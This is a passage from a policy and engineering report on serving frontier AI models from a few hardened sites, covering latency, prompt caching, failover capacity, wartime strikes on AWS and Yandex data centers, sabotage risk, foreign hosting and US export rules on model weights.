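| Tokyo | 165 ms | 100 ms |
| Sydney | 201 ms | 141 ms |
| Johannesburg | 219 ms | 277 ms |
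| Singapore | 223 ms | 163 ms |
| Pune, India | 241 ms | 221 ms |

With one site on each coast, every city in the table would be within 221 ms of the weights. A third site in the middle of the country would not, by Microsoft's figures, reduce the delay for any of them, and only a site abroad would reduce it much.

The Milan engineer's requests may already be crossing the Atlantic, because every Region that AWS names as processing requests to Claude Fable 5.1 is in the United States or Canada.

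A browser or program usually needs two network round trips to set up an encrypted connection and a third to send the question and receive the first token. For someone in Sydney connecting to Virginia, network travel therefore adds about 600 ms to the first question and about 200 ms to each later one.

### Three cases

Distance delays the start of an answer but not its pace, because services stream the answer as the model generates it. Suppose the model generates 50 tokens a second, or one every 20 ms, and each token takes 100 ms to reach the reader. The data center sends each token without waiting for confirmation that the previous one arrived, so tokens still arrive 20 ms apart, with about five in transit at any moment. On a long route, a lost packet can hold up the text behind it until a replacement arrives, so the stream may sometimes stutter.

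The following cases are illustrative and assume a round trip of 200 ms.

In the first, a person asks a chatbot a question and gets a 500-token answer at 50 tokens a second. *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5*, a comparison by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, lists similar speeds of 54 tokens a second for Astra and 52 for Opus 5. The answer takes 10 seconds to write, so distance adds 2% to that time. The same delay adds 20% to a 50-token answer, which takes one second.

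In the second, an agent works on the engineer's computer and makes 200 tool calls, each of which depends on the result of the previous one. Each call takes 100 ms to reach her machine, and the result takes 100 ms to return, so distance adds 40 seconds to the job. If the model needs three seconds per step to read, think and write, the job grows from ten minutes to ten minutes and 40 seconds, and she would hardly notice. If it needs only half a second, the job grows from 100 seconds to 140. An agent that asks for ten files at once makes only one round trip.

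The last case is a spoken conversation. Suppose a designer wants the reply to begin within 300 ms after the speaker stops. Sending the speaker's last words to the site and the first sound back takes 200 ms, which leaves 100 ms to detect that the speaker has finished, work out a reply and turn it into sound. With a 500 ms target, travel would still take 40% of the time. The delay also affects interruptions, because the model keeps talking until the user's interruption reaches it, though the user's device can mute the sound at once.

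Streaming reduces part of this delay. Zhang and McDonald (2026) explain in *How OpenAI delivers low-latency voice AI at scale* that a spoken agent can transcribe and reason while the person is still talking. This moves computing out of the pause before the reply, but the last word still has to travel the full distance to the data center.

### How slow the strongest models already are

The models that a company would most want to protect are also the ones that keep users waiting longest. The delay comes mainly from their reasoning, and customers can usually choose how much effort the model puts into it. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* gives the average time until the first token of the actual answer, after any reasoning:

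| Reasoning effort | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| None | not listed | 1.2 s |
| Low | 2.8 s | 3.7 s |
| Medium | 4.8 s | 5.1 s |
| High | 18.0 s | 17.5 s |
| Extra high | 30.8 s | 35.6 s |
| Maximum | 62.6 s | 130.2 s |

An extra 200 ms would lengthen the shortest of these waits by 16% and the longest by less than 0.2%. A customer who pays for maximum effort could not tell from the delay which continent the answer came from.

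Long prompts also make the delay from distance less noticeable. The research organization Epoch AI switched reasoning off, sent prompts of various lengths and asked for a one-word reply. By its fitted estimates, GPT-6 Sol took 1.3 seconds to start replying to a prompt of about 50,000 tokens and 17.4 seconds for one of about 850,000. For Claude Opus 5, each additional 10,000 tokens added about 0.22 seconds, so a 200 ms trip takes about as long as processing 9,000 tokens, or nearly 7,000 words. Opus 5's times varied a lot between similar requests, which Epoch AI thinks was probably due largely to queueing and routing.

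A hardened site would add its own delay by checking whatever crosses its boundary, even for nearby users. Checking the format of a short question should take milliseconds, but screening it with another AI model could take much longer, possibly longer than sending it across an ocean.

### When a distant site answers sooner

If the nearest site is busy, a distant one with spare capacity can respond faster. Martin and Dogar (2026), in *WANSpec*, collected more than 900,000 timings of very short prompts sent to Claude 3 Haiku, a small older model, through Amazon Bedrock. The prompts went from seven AWS Regions to six, over three days in August 2025 and again in January 2026. The median wait was shortest when the model ran in a nearby Region. But for requests from London, Virginia and Oregon, the 95th-percentile wait, which only the slowest 5% of requests exceed, was shortest when the model ran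 on another continent.

Martin and Dogar attribute this to queues. In the 2026 run, the time to open a connection stayed steady while waits for the model jumped, and London was slowest during its own working day. They couldn't see inside Bedrock, so the queue explanation is an inference. Queues for a frontier model on scarcer chips could also behave differently.

A large pool of replicas absorbs bursts better than several small ones, because a request can go to any free replica. But if a company closes 17 sites without replacing all their chips at the remaining three, longer queues could delay users by far more than 200 ms, and there would be fewer other sites to handle the overflow.

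Unlike distance, crowding can also slow the stream. Toniolo and colleagues ran an open model in Virginia, Frankfurt and Seoul, with requests entering in Virginia. Their system chose a site by weighing travel time, queues and saved prompts, with weights tuned on half an hour of traffic. On traffic from the next two days, it cut the 95th-percentile time to first token by 6.9% to 15.5% compared with a simpler rule that kept each conversation at one site. In another experiment, tuning led the system to ignore queues and send every request to nearby Virginia. First tokens arrived 17% sooner than under the next-best rule, but the slowest complete answers took much longer. The software there adds new requests to the batch that the chips are already working on, so an answer starts promptly but then shares the chips with all the others.

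Before language models, operators of web services had little reason to move requests between continents. Xia, Mao and colleagues (2025) point out in *SkyLB* that the crossing can take up to 200 ms, which is longer than the tens of milliseconds often needed to process a web page but shorter than the seconds or tens of seconds a language model can spend on one request. They spread up to 12 replicas of a small Llama model across the United States, Europe and Asia, and put a load balancer, which assigns requests to replicas, in each region. Each load balancer used local replicas first and sent requests abroad only when those were full.

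The design's median and average times to first token were between 16% and 58% of those of the systems it was compared with. Most of those systems had a single load balancer in the United States, so a request from Asia could cross the Pacific to reach it and cross back to reach a replica in Asia. The design also reused saved prompts and steered requests away from full replicas, so shorter trips explain only part of the gain. A company with three hardened sites could copy the design's regional balancers and avoid these detours, but not its local replicas.

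### Shortening the trip without moving the weights

#### Connection points near users

A company can place connection points close to its users and keep the weights far away. OpenAI does something similar for speech. Zhang and McDonald describe relays around the world that receive packets near the user and carry them over OpenAI's own network, which reduces delay, variation and packet loss. A relay reads just enough of each packet to forward it and cannot decrypt the sound. Another service, the transceiver, holds the session's encryption keys, decrypts the audio and passes it on to the models. Neither machine needs the weights, but a spy in a relay could learn who is connecting, when, and how much they send, and a spy in a transceiver could listen to the conversations.

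An ordinary web service can save more time by letting the nearby connection point help set up the encrypted connection. In the Sydney example, a point 10 ms away with a permanently open link to Virginia would cut the travel time for a first question from about 600 ms to about 230 ms. But that point then holds keys and can read the question, unless the user's software adds another layer of encryption that only the hardened site can remove. Either way, data must still cross the ocean, so connection points do little to reduce the delay in a spoken conversation once it has started.

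#### Tools beside the model

Much of the agent's 40 seconds would disappear if its tools ran near the model. At 2 ms per round trip, 200 calls would add only 0.4 seconds. Web search and test runs of code are easy to move, but calls to a database that has to stay in the customer's office would still have the longer delay.

The customer's files would then have to be stored on machines near the site, which gives an attacker another place to look for them. The tools also run unfamiliar code and read the open web, so the developer should keep the tools away from the weights, in the outer zone or in an ordinary building nearby. The tools' results would still have to pass the inner zone's checks.

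The developer can also leave the tools on the customer's machine and reduce the number of round trips. The model writes a short program that makes 50 calls there and returns one combined result. This saves 49 round trips, or almost ten seconds, without moving any files. But the model can't correct a mistake until all 50 calls have run.

#### Small models near the user

For speech, a small model near the user could detect when the speaker has finished, begin the reply and answer easy questions itself, while the large model works on the hard ones. The small model's weights would sit at many lightly protected sites, so the developer would have to accept the risk of theft. That risk is easier to accept if the small model is far weaker than the large one. If the small model was trained to imitate the large one, though, stealing it could give a thief some of the large model's abilities. Recordings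 of users' voices would also pass through all these sites.

Martin and Dogar split the work differently. Their system builds on speculative decoding, in which a small "draft" model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which is faster than generating them one by one. They run the large model in the main data center and much of the drafting in another. In a test between data centers on the US East Coast, this moved half of the drafting steps away from the main site and slightly shortened the total time. In simulations, the speedup shrank as the round trip between the data centers grew, until the system was about as fast as ordinary speculative decoding. The system therefore frees scarce chips at the central site, but users overseas would still wait for data to cross the ocean.

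At a hardened site, this arrangement would need a constant exchange across the boundary. The distant machine has to receive each token that the large model outputs, including its reasoning if the system drafts that too. In that case, the developer would lose the fivefold cut in outgoing data that came from keeping reasoning text inside in the earlier example. The site would also have to check the guesses coming back, since they are another input from outside.

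#### Saved prompts

Caching prompts could save far more time than a long network trip adds. After a model reads a prompt, the site can store the intermediate results and skip that work when the next request begins with the same text. An agent resends its growing history at every step, so most of each prompt is repeated. If 90,000 tokens of a 100,000-token prompt are cached, caching would save about two seconds per step at Epoch AI's reading rate for Claude Opus 5. Over 200 steps, that is more than six minutes, compared with 40 seconds of travel.

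A cache helps only if the request goes to the site that holds it. Ling, Fang and Qian (2026), in *KVCompass*, propose sending a request to a cache in another region only when the reading time saved exceeds the extra network delay. At their typical reading speed of 0.1 ms per token, it takes about 2,000 cached tokens to make up for an extra 200 ms of delay. They replayed a public collection of chatbot conversations and found that about 17% of the possible reuse of shared text was between regions, where today's routers miss it. A company with few sites would miss less of this reuse, because more requests would arrive where the cache already is.

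A hardened site also has to keep its caches inside. Ling and colleagues put one cache entry at hundreds of megabytes. Under the illustrative limit of 0.1 MB per second for one group of chips, a 300 MB entry would take 50 minutes to send to another site, too long to be useful there.

Caches hold customers' text in processed form, so they need the same protection as the text itself. If customers share a cache, one can also guess the opening of another's prompt, send it, and learn from an unusually quick reply that the guess was right. Giving each customer a separate cache prevents this but ends reuse between customers. Agents lose little from this. In a dataset that Toniolo and colleagues modeled on a week of real traffic with long prompts, 89% of the input repeated the same user's earlier text and only 0.3% repeated another user's. In a collection of public chatbot conversations, where many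 people used the same templates, 28% of the input repeated another user's text.

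## Outages, disasters and attacks on the sites themselves

A fire that closes one site removes a twentieth of a model's computing capacity if the model runs on 20 equal sites, and a third if it runs on three. A company that serves a model from a few sites therefore has to keep more spare chips or turn away more customers when a site fails.

### How much spare capacity one failure requires

Suppose S equal sites serve a model and one of them fails. The other S − 1 sites have to carry all of the peak demand, D, so each site needs a capacity of D/(S − 1). All S sites together then have S × D/(S − 1), which exceeds D by

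spare capacity = 1/(S − 1) of demand.

The table applies this to the illustrative fleet from the first section, which needs 7,700 replicas at its peak.

| Equal sites | Spare capacity needed to lose one | Replicas in the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 15,400 |
| 3 | 50% | 11,550 |
| 5 | 25% | 9,625 |
| 10 | 11% | about 8,600 |
| 20 | 5% | about 8,100 |

A service spread across S sites needs spare capacity of k/(S − k) to survive losing k of them at once. To survive losing two, it needs 11% spare capacity with 20 sites and 200% with three.

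Sites of unequal size need more spare capacity than equal ones. If one site holds half of the replicas and two others hold a quarter each, the two smaller sites must carry the full load when the largest fails. The company then needs 100% spare capacity, the same as with two equal sites.

A company that pays for the spare capacity may get more reliable service from three sites than from 20. Suppose each site is out of service 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and the sites fail independently. Three sites with 50% spare capacity fall short only when at least two are down at once, which happens for less than three hours a year. Twenty sites with 5% spare capacity fall short for about 148 hours a year, because two are down at once more often. Losing two sites leaves the three-site fleet with half the capacity it needs and the 20-site fleet with about 95%. Even so, if demand stayed at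 its peak all year, the three-site fleet would turn away about one hour's worth of work, compared with eight for the 20-site fleet. The three-site fleet loses this advantage if one event can close two of its sites.

In the first minutes after a failure, the remaining sites need more capacity than the formula gives. The failed site's cached prompts are lost, so if an agent had 90,000 of its 100,000 tokens cached there, its new site must process all 100,000 on the first step instead of 10,000.

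A company could use the spare chips for jobs that can wait, such as overnight processing of documents, and drop those jobs when a site fails.

### Running short

If three sites run at 90% of capacity with no chips set aside and one fails, the other two receive 135% of the work they can do. After an hour, a new request waits behind 21 minutes of unfinished work, and the wait grows by 21 minutes every hour. Most people would give up or send the request again, and the repeated requests would make the queue longer.

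The company can instead reject about 26% of requests immediately and answer the rest at normal speed. It then has to decide whose requests matter most. Engineers at the Russian technology company Yandex had to make similar decisions when Ukrainian drone strikes disabled much of its infrastructure in October 2026. Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) reports that they first restored access to money, transfers and payments, then turned to loans and transaction histories.

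Sending some requests to a weaker model is a less disruptive fallback. If that model needs a fifth as much computing per request, the two remaining sites in the example could serve everyone by sending it about a third of the requests. The company could also run it in ordinary data centers, if it can tolerate that model being stolen. A hardened site with fixed software would need to have the weaker model approved and installed before the emergency. Yandex's taxi service used an even simpler fallback, with drivers taking orders by phone and receiving addresses by text message.

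### What another site can and cannot fix

Extra sites help when a failure is confined to one site, but much less when it affects a program, password or network that every site depends on.

| Cause of the outage | Does another site help? | What else the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Power or cooling failure | Yes | Separate power supplies |
| Fire or flood | Yes | Enough distance between the sites |
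| Cut cable | Yes | Separate cable routes |
| War or regional disaster | Only outside the affected area | Sites in different regions |
| Faulty software update | Only if the sites update at different times | A quick way to undo the update |
| Faulty routing of requests | No | A second, independent way to reach the sites |
| Expired credential | Not if the sites share it | Separate credentials with different expiry dates |

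On 12 June 2025, Google Cloud failed in regions around the world at almost the same time. According to Google's incident report, engineers had added a feature two weeks earlier to the system that checks whether requests are authorized, and a policy change with blank fields exposed a flaw in the new code. Google copies such policies worldwide within seconds, so the system crashed everywhere, and more regions would not have shortened the outage. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes, but one large region took almost three hours to recover because the restarting programs overloaded a database they all used.

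The usual defense against a bad software update is to update one site, wait, and then update the next. With three sites, a bad update at the first one takes out a third of the capacity, so the spare chips that would make up for a site lost to fire also make up for this loss. A site could also update a few groups of chips at a time. The designers of the most secure sites favor fixed software, which reduces the risk further because there are fewer updates to go wrong.

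Other security measures create new ways to fail. A replica that gets the decryption key for the weights from a key broker needs that broker every time it starts. If the broker's certificate expires, running replicas keep answering requests, but no replica that restarts can load the model. A brief power cut before the certificate is renewed would leave a whole site unable to serve the model, even though its chips still worked. Giving each site its own broker would limit the failure to one site, but there would be more brokers to guard.

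Using different kinds of equipment protects against flaws that all copies of one product share. The government control catalog behind the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* recommends this, but warns that the added complexity can lead to mistakes and wrong settings. The Standard requires it for encryption on links between facilities, which must pass through two devices from different suppliers in series. This keeps the data secret if one device has a flaw, but the link works only while both devices work, so the second device makes an outage more likely. A company that wants both secrecy and reliability needs two such links, each with its own pair of devices.

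### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

Two recent wartime cases show what happens when several sites fail together. In March 2026, during the Iran war, AWS confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility for an attack on an AWS building in Bahrain, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*.

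AWS divides each Region into availability zones, each with one or more data centers, so that customers can survive the loss of one zone. The strikes in the UAE impaired two of the three zones there. w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* reports that AWS said the third worked normally, but that some services there suffered because they depended on the other two. The strikes damaged structures and power equipment, and firefighting caused water damage. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the outages affected banking and payments.

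In Bahrain, AWS began advising customers to move to other Regions after the first zone was damaged. Most did so before a second zone failed in April and the whole Region became unavailable. In mid-September, AWS said it could not restore access to the Bahrain Region or to one of the UAE zones. It said the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (The Times of Israel, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*). Some customers lost data permanently (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). AWS planned to give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

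By the formula above, three equal zones need 200% spare capacity to survive losing two. Few companies would buy that much, so distance protected customers better than spare chips nearby. Three hardened sites in one state would have the same weakness as three zones in one Region if a war or a large storm reached all of them.

### Yandex's data centers in Russia

Yandex had more data centers than AWS had zones in the UAE, and they were farther apart. Ukrainian drones hit its data center in Sasovo on 8 October 2026, the one in Kaluga on 9 October and the one in Vladimir on 11 October. Yandex had six data centers in total according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026), or five according to Antoniuk's *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (2026). Kyiv called the strikes a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers.

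After the first strike, Yandex moved work to its other facilities, which were operating normally. But it warned cloud customers that they might not be able to create new resources and advised them to move their work elsewhere. The company had apparently kept enough capacity for much of its existing work but not for growth.

The second strike completely disabled several modules of the Kaluga data center, and Yandex said it was hard to estimate when the equipment would work again, according to Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex's data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026). The third strike shut down the Vladimir data center while the one in Sasovo was still out of service. People in Russia, Kazakhstan and other countries had trouble paying, ordering taxis and opening files. The problems also affected a continuous glucose monitoring service for people with diabetes.

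Key services returned only at the end of October, about three weeks after the first strike. Yandex opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, which usually takes months. It kept copies of users' files at several sites, and a file stayed available as long as one copy did. Even so, full recovery took weeks because engineers had to rebuild racks of storage and reassemble damaged fragments. TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* (2026) reports that 2.84% of the affected cloud customers' data could not be recovered. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing.

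A model's weights are easier to replace than this kind of data because every other site has a copy. Customers' files and conversations need separate backups. Chips may also survive the loss of their building. According to UA.News' *Firma Yandex ukryła swoje superkomputery po atakach dronów*, Yandex said the strikes had not damaged its three supercomputers, which it uses to train language models, and that it had moved them to new data centers. This is the company's own claim about a military target, so it deserves some caution.

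On 18 October, a drone hit a data center of another Russian company, the internet firm VK, which said its services continued as usual. VK may have had enough reserve capacity, or the damage may have been slight.

After strikes on its data centers, Yandex said in a press release that it is moving toward a more distributed way of operating, as reported in *После атак на дата-центры «Яндекс» восстановил все сервисы* (2026). A developer worried about theft of its model weights would do the opposite and concentrate them in fewer sites.

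### Do a few known sites invite attack?

Sabotage can be a cheaper way than drones to disable a data center. A 2025 report by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security, describes an attack that could cost as little as $20,000 and shut down a $2 billion data center for six months to a year. The version TIME saw left out how the attack works, so outsiders can't check the figures. The report also describes an attempted attack on one component at an American company's AI data center that would have shut the building down for months if it had succeeded.

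The long repair times make such attacks attractive. Many data center parts, including generators and transformers, come mostly or entirely from China, and buyers may wait years for them. Gladstone AI expects China to delay deliveries further if it thinks the United States is close to building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. IAPS points out that an attacker can also tamper with cooling or power equipment before installation.

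Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state would try to stop a rival from building AI that could give the rival dominance. It could start with covert sabotage and cyberattacks, and eventually strike the data centers. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and they recommend building large AI data centers far from cities.

The argument applies most directly to sites that train new models. A rival has less reason to attack a site that only answers customers' questions, but the same chips could run AI systems that do research. An attacker that cannot tell which work a site does might strike it anyway.

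Concentrating the service in fewer sites reduces the number an attacker has to disable. To cut service to about half of demand, an attacker would have to disable two sites in a fleet of three with 50% spare capacity, but ten or eleven in a fleet of 20 with 5%. If sites within each fleet take about the same effort to disable, each of the three would have to be roughly five times as hard to disable as each of the 20 to give the same protection.

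The reply is that a company can make a few sites correspondingly harder to disable. It could surround three sites with air defenses, bury critical equipment and store spare transformers at each one. Doing this at 20 sites would cost far more, and governments have a limited number of interceptors to lend. A company that needs only three sites can also choose the safest places. Drones have reached the Gulf and central Russia from nearby war zones, but they could not easily reach the middle of the United States from there.

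Defenses against theft only partly protect a site from sabotage. Guards, walls and vetted staff help against saboteurs who come in person. But transformers, power lines and cooling equipment often sit outside the sealed rooms, and a drone can stop the service by destroying them without going near the model weights. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* leaves open which physical rules apply, since that depends on whether a company worries only about theft or also about sabotage.

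Hardened rooms could also slow the response to an attack. In the UAE, emergency crews fighting a fire at one AWS data center reportedly cut power to the site and its generators. At a secure site, guards would have to admit firefighters quickly while keeping outsiders away from the model weights. Technicians would then need escorts for every repair.

Secrecy offers little protection for large sites, because a site that draws hundreds of megawatts needs power lines and construction crews that are hard to hide. In April 2026, Iran's armed forces published a video with a map that they said showed Stargate UAE, a planned data center complex near Abu Dhabi that OpenAI is helping to build. Its location was not publicly known, but two people familiar with the matter confirmed it to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

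The UAE is considering both dispersing and fortifying its data centers. The government had planned a single campus of 26 square kilometers with 5 gigawatts of capacity, but unnamed sources told Reuters that it would now probably spread most of the project across the country. The 1-gigawatt first phase would continue in one place with added protection. The options include interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling. Officials are also considering putting the facilities with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said work was progressing as planned, and Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to approval.

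A developer would also benefit from putting only its most sensitive systems in the best-protected places. It could serve its strongest model from three buried or heavily defended sites and leave everything else dispersed. An attack could still interrupt that model, but customers could fall back on its other models.

### Switching between isolated sites

The *SL5 Standard* bans direct network links between Weight Enclaves, so an enclave can replace a failed one only if it already has a copy of the model weights.

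When each enclave has them, the switch can happen outside the enclaves. For example, a gateway that receives customers' requests can send them to the Oregon site instead of the Virginia site, and the two enclaves never communicate. Data diodes prevent the gateway from checking whether Virginia has failed, but the enclave can send a short status message every second through its outgoing diode, and the gateway can treat missing messages as a failure. These messages use a negligible part of the outflow limit. The company needs more than one gateway, because the failure of a single gateway would cut customers off from both sites.

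A standby site without the weights would be much less useful. Sending them over the network would take months under the outflow limit, so a courier would have to carry them. Flying them across the country might take a day, and staff at both ends would still have to approve the transfer and unlock the file. That is fast enough if a site has been destroyed, but not for a two-hour power cut. Storing an encrypted copy at the standby site in advance removes the delay but creates another copy that a thief could try to steal.

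Couriers also bring new versions of the model, so the sites may briefly have different versions. If the gateway moves a customer to a site with the older version, the answers could change in the middle of a task. Sites can avoid this by keeping the previous version on disk until they all have the new one, although switching back takes time because the chips have to load the old weights.

Conversations are harder to move than models. The customer's software or the outer zone can resend the visible text, but the model's private reasoning may exist only at the failed site. Copying that reasoning to another site would use outflow that the company saves by keeping it inside. After a failure, an agent would have to continue from its visible answers and tool results, so it might repeat work or make different choices. For a long task, the agent could save a short summary of its progress outside the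 site every few steps.

The *SL5 Standard* names availability as one of its three security objectives, along with secrecy and protection from tampering. Yet version 0.1 has no section on contingency planning, which is a separate family of controls in the government catalog it extends. Like the measures the draft covers, a second hardened site takes years to prepare. If a company waits for an outage before starting on the second site, it will have no secure place to move its strongest model until that site is ready.

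## Customers and sites outside the home country

When one site fails, a spare site can't serve every customer. If a German bank's contract forbids processing its data outside Europe, a working site in Virginia can't replace a broken one in Frankfurt. Legal or contractual limits like this are called data residency requirements. They are one reason companies run their models from many countries, along with governments' desire for control and the search for electricity.

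### Why fleets spread abroad

In parts of the United States, a large data center can wait years for a grid connection. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a scoping paper from the American think tank Brookings, also lists slow permits, scarce equipment and growing local opposition as obstacles. Some counties already have moratoriums on new data centers. Other countries offer plentiful energy, fast permits and subsidies, and the Gulf states also invest their sovereign wealth in AI infrastructure.

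Brookings also gives reasons to doubt that the need for power alone will force the strongest models abroad. The United States still powers new sites faster than most countries, and developers there increasingly build power plants beside their data centers to avoid waiting for a grid connection. For sites that answer users' questions, Brookings's argument for building abroad relies more on being close to users, which shortens delays and lowers bandwidth costs. The shorter delay matters little when a model reasons for many seconds before it answers.

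Governments have their own reasons to want a site on their soil, since they can inspect it, regulate it and, in a crisis, put pressure on the company that runs it. A country whose banks and ministries depend on a model will value that influence, but the model's owner has reason to fear it.

### Choosing where a request goes

AWS's Bedrock service handles data residency through its routing settings. Some models can be set to keep each request in a single Region or a geographic group of Regions instead of routing it globally. The customer's stored data stays in the source Region even when prompts and answers are sent between Regions.

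Customers can choose to have their requests processed in a particular region only if AWS has put the model's weights there. In AWS's listings from late 2026, a customer who requires processing in Europe can use Claude Opus 5, but not Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. If Anthropic moved Opus 5 to three American sites, customers who require processing in Europe, Australia or India would lose access to it too. They would have to use a weaker model that still runs locally.

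The surcharge for the restricted settings, which is 10% for GPT-6 Astra, gives a rough idea of how much location matters to customers. AWS doesn't publish how many customers pay it. Those who are legally required to use these settings would probably pay much more, since they would otherwise go without the model.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not require anyone to process data in Europe, but it sets conditions for sending personal data (information about identifiable people) abroad. A company may send the data to a country whose protections the European Commission has judged adequate. Otherwise it can sign standard contract clauses with the recipient, but it must then check whether the recipient's government could override them.

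In 2015 and 2020, the EU's Court of Justice struck down Commission decisions that allowed transfers of personal data to the United States, largely because of American surveillance laws. The Commission adopted a third decision in 2023, which covers transfers to American companies that sign up to a set of privacy rules.

If the Milan engineer's program contains no personal data, the GDPR's transfer rules don't apply to it, but her employer might still insist on European processing. A company that had to rewrite its contracts after the two court rulings may not want to do it again, and "your data never leaves the EU" is easy to explain to clients. Some national rules on health records or state secrets are stricter than the GDPR, but much of the demand for European processing comes from contracts and company policy.

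Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order American providers to hand over data they control, wherever it is stored, so processing data in Europe doesn't protect it from these orders. A customer who wants to be out of reach of American law needs a provider that isn't subject to it, and an American developer is unlikely to give such a provider its model weights.

| What the customer requires | Usual source of the requirement | Could a fleet located only in the US meet it? |
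|---|---|---|
| Lawful handling of personal data | GDPR | Usually, under the 2023 decision or contract clauses |
| Storage in a given country | Some national rules, contracts | Yes, if the customer's files stay there |
| Processing in the EU | Mostly contracts and company policy | No |
| No exposure to American law | Some governments' policies | No, and an American company's site in Europe couldn't either |

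### What a foreign site adds to the risk

Model weights stored abroad are exposed to the same thieves as weights stored at home, and also to the host state. Brookings divides the risks of overseas sites into theft and sabotage, the host state's legal powers, long-term dependency, and physical danger. Google.org funds the project and is the charitable arm of Google, which builds data centers in many countries.

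A site abroad needs technicians and guards who live nearby, and the company depends partly on the host country's records and police to vet them. If the host's intelligence service wants the model weights, it may be helping to vet the people it plans to recruit.

Host governments may also have legal powers to make a company disclose data or change how it operates, and Brookings warns that even close allies' laws don't always match American interests. An order to change operations could do more harm than a demand for data, for example if a court required the operator to connect monitoring equipment inside the part of the site that holds the weights.

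Outright seizure is less likely, but it would defeat several of a hardened site's protections. If soldiers took over a building where replicas were running, the developer could refuse to release the key to the encrypted weights on disk, provided its key broker was in another country. But the weights in the accelerators' memory are decrypted, and they stay there while the power is on. The developer would want to cut the power at once to erase them, and the soldiers would want to keep the machines running. If the soldiers kept the power on, they could attack the chips directly, and the outflow limit would no longer protect the weights. Vendors of commercial confidential computing don't claim to protect against that kind of attack.

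Brookings notes that a single accelerator such as NVIDIA's H100 is small enough to smuggle. Someone who unplugs and steals one gets computing power but no model weights.

A company's home government can't send police or air defenses to a foreign site without the host country's consent. Brookings argues that no agreement with a host can guarantee a site's physical safety, and the strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf support this.

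Brookings compares dependence on foreign AI sites to the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips. If many AI sites that are slow to rebuild are located abroad, their host countries gain influence over American decisions, and the United States may have to defend them. This risk applies mostly to large training clusters. A company can replace a foreign serving site with one at home if it has spare chips there, though it would lose the customers who require local processing.

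Under the earlier formula, again with illustrative numbers, three home sites with a 2% yearly risk each and a shared risk of 10% have a 15% chance of theft. Adding a fourth site abroad raises that chance to 17% if the site's own risk is also 2%, and to 24% if it is 10%. The decision therefore depends on how secure the foreign site is, and nobody has published an estimate of that.

Brookings asks which workloads can go to which countries under what conditions, and doesn't conclude that foreign hosting is unacceptable. It says the answer will depend on who operates the site, what runs there and how closely the host's aims match American ones. It considers the risks greatest for sites that develop frontier models, including those that run models for research. But a site that only serves customers is just as exposed to theft of a finished model, because it holds the same model file.

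### American rules on weights abroad

The United States once had a general rule on where companies may keep model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in the last week of the Biden administration. BIS argued that the most capable models could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyberattacks. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the broader aim as keeping most AI data centers in the United States and allied countries.

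The rule created a new export category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models and would have required a license to export them to any country. The category initially covered models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The threshold could rise because the category excluded any model trained with less computing than needed to match the best openly published one.

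An exception covered companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and ten of the EU's 27 members. BIS (2025) let these companies move weights without a license to any country except those under American arms embargoes, such as China, if the storage site met security conditions. An American company could have put weights in Abu Dhabi, but a Polish company asking for the same weights would have faced a presumption of denial.

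The storage sites had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest ordinary standard for cloud services that handle unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm compliance every year. Server areas could not have windows, and each site needed either a round-the-clock patrol or intrusion sensors with a response within 15 minutes. Operators also needed procedures to prevent the seizure of chips. These requirements are serious but well short of the *SL5 Standard*'s, which include shielded racks, isolated networks and a two-person rule.

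BIS also limited where companies with a general authorization to build data centers around the world could put their computing power. An American company with this status had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. It could put no more than 25% outside the allied group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. With 1,000 megawatts of identical chips, it could have placed at most 70 megawatts in the UAE. The rule set no maximum number of sites.

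The diffusion rule also let foreign customers keep calling models over the internet. BIS promised not to restrict such access for overseas data centers unless it did the same for computing in the United States. The rule would therefore have caused no trouble for a developer with a few American sites.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. BIS called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that companies such as NVIDIA had opposed the rule and that BIS promised a replacement but gave no date. The text stayed in the regulations for another year and a half.

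The replacement rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It removed category 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so no published American export rule now specifically covers the weights of frontier models. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule also removed the program that set security conditions for foreign data centers.

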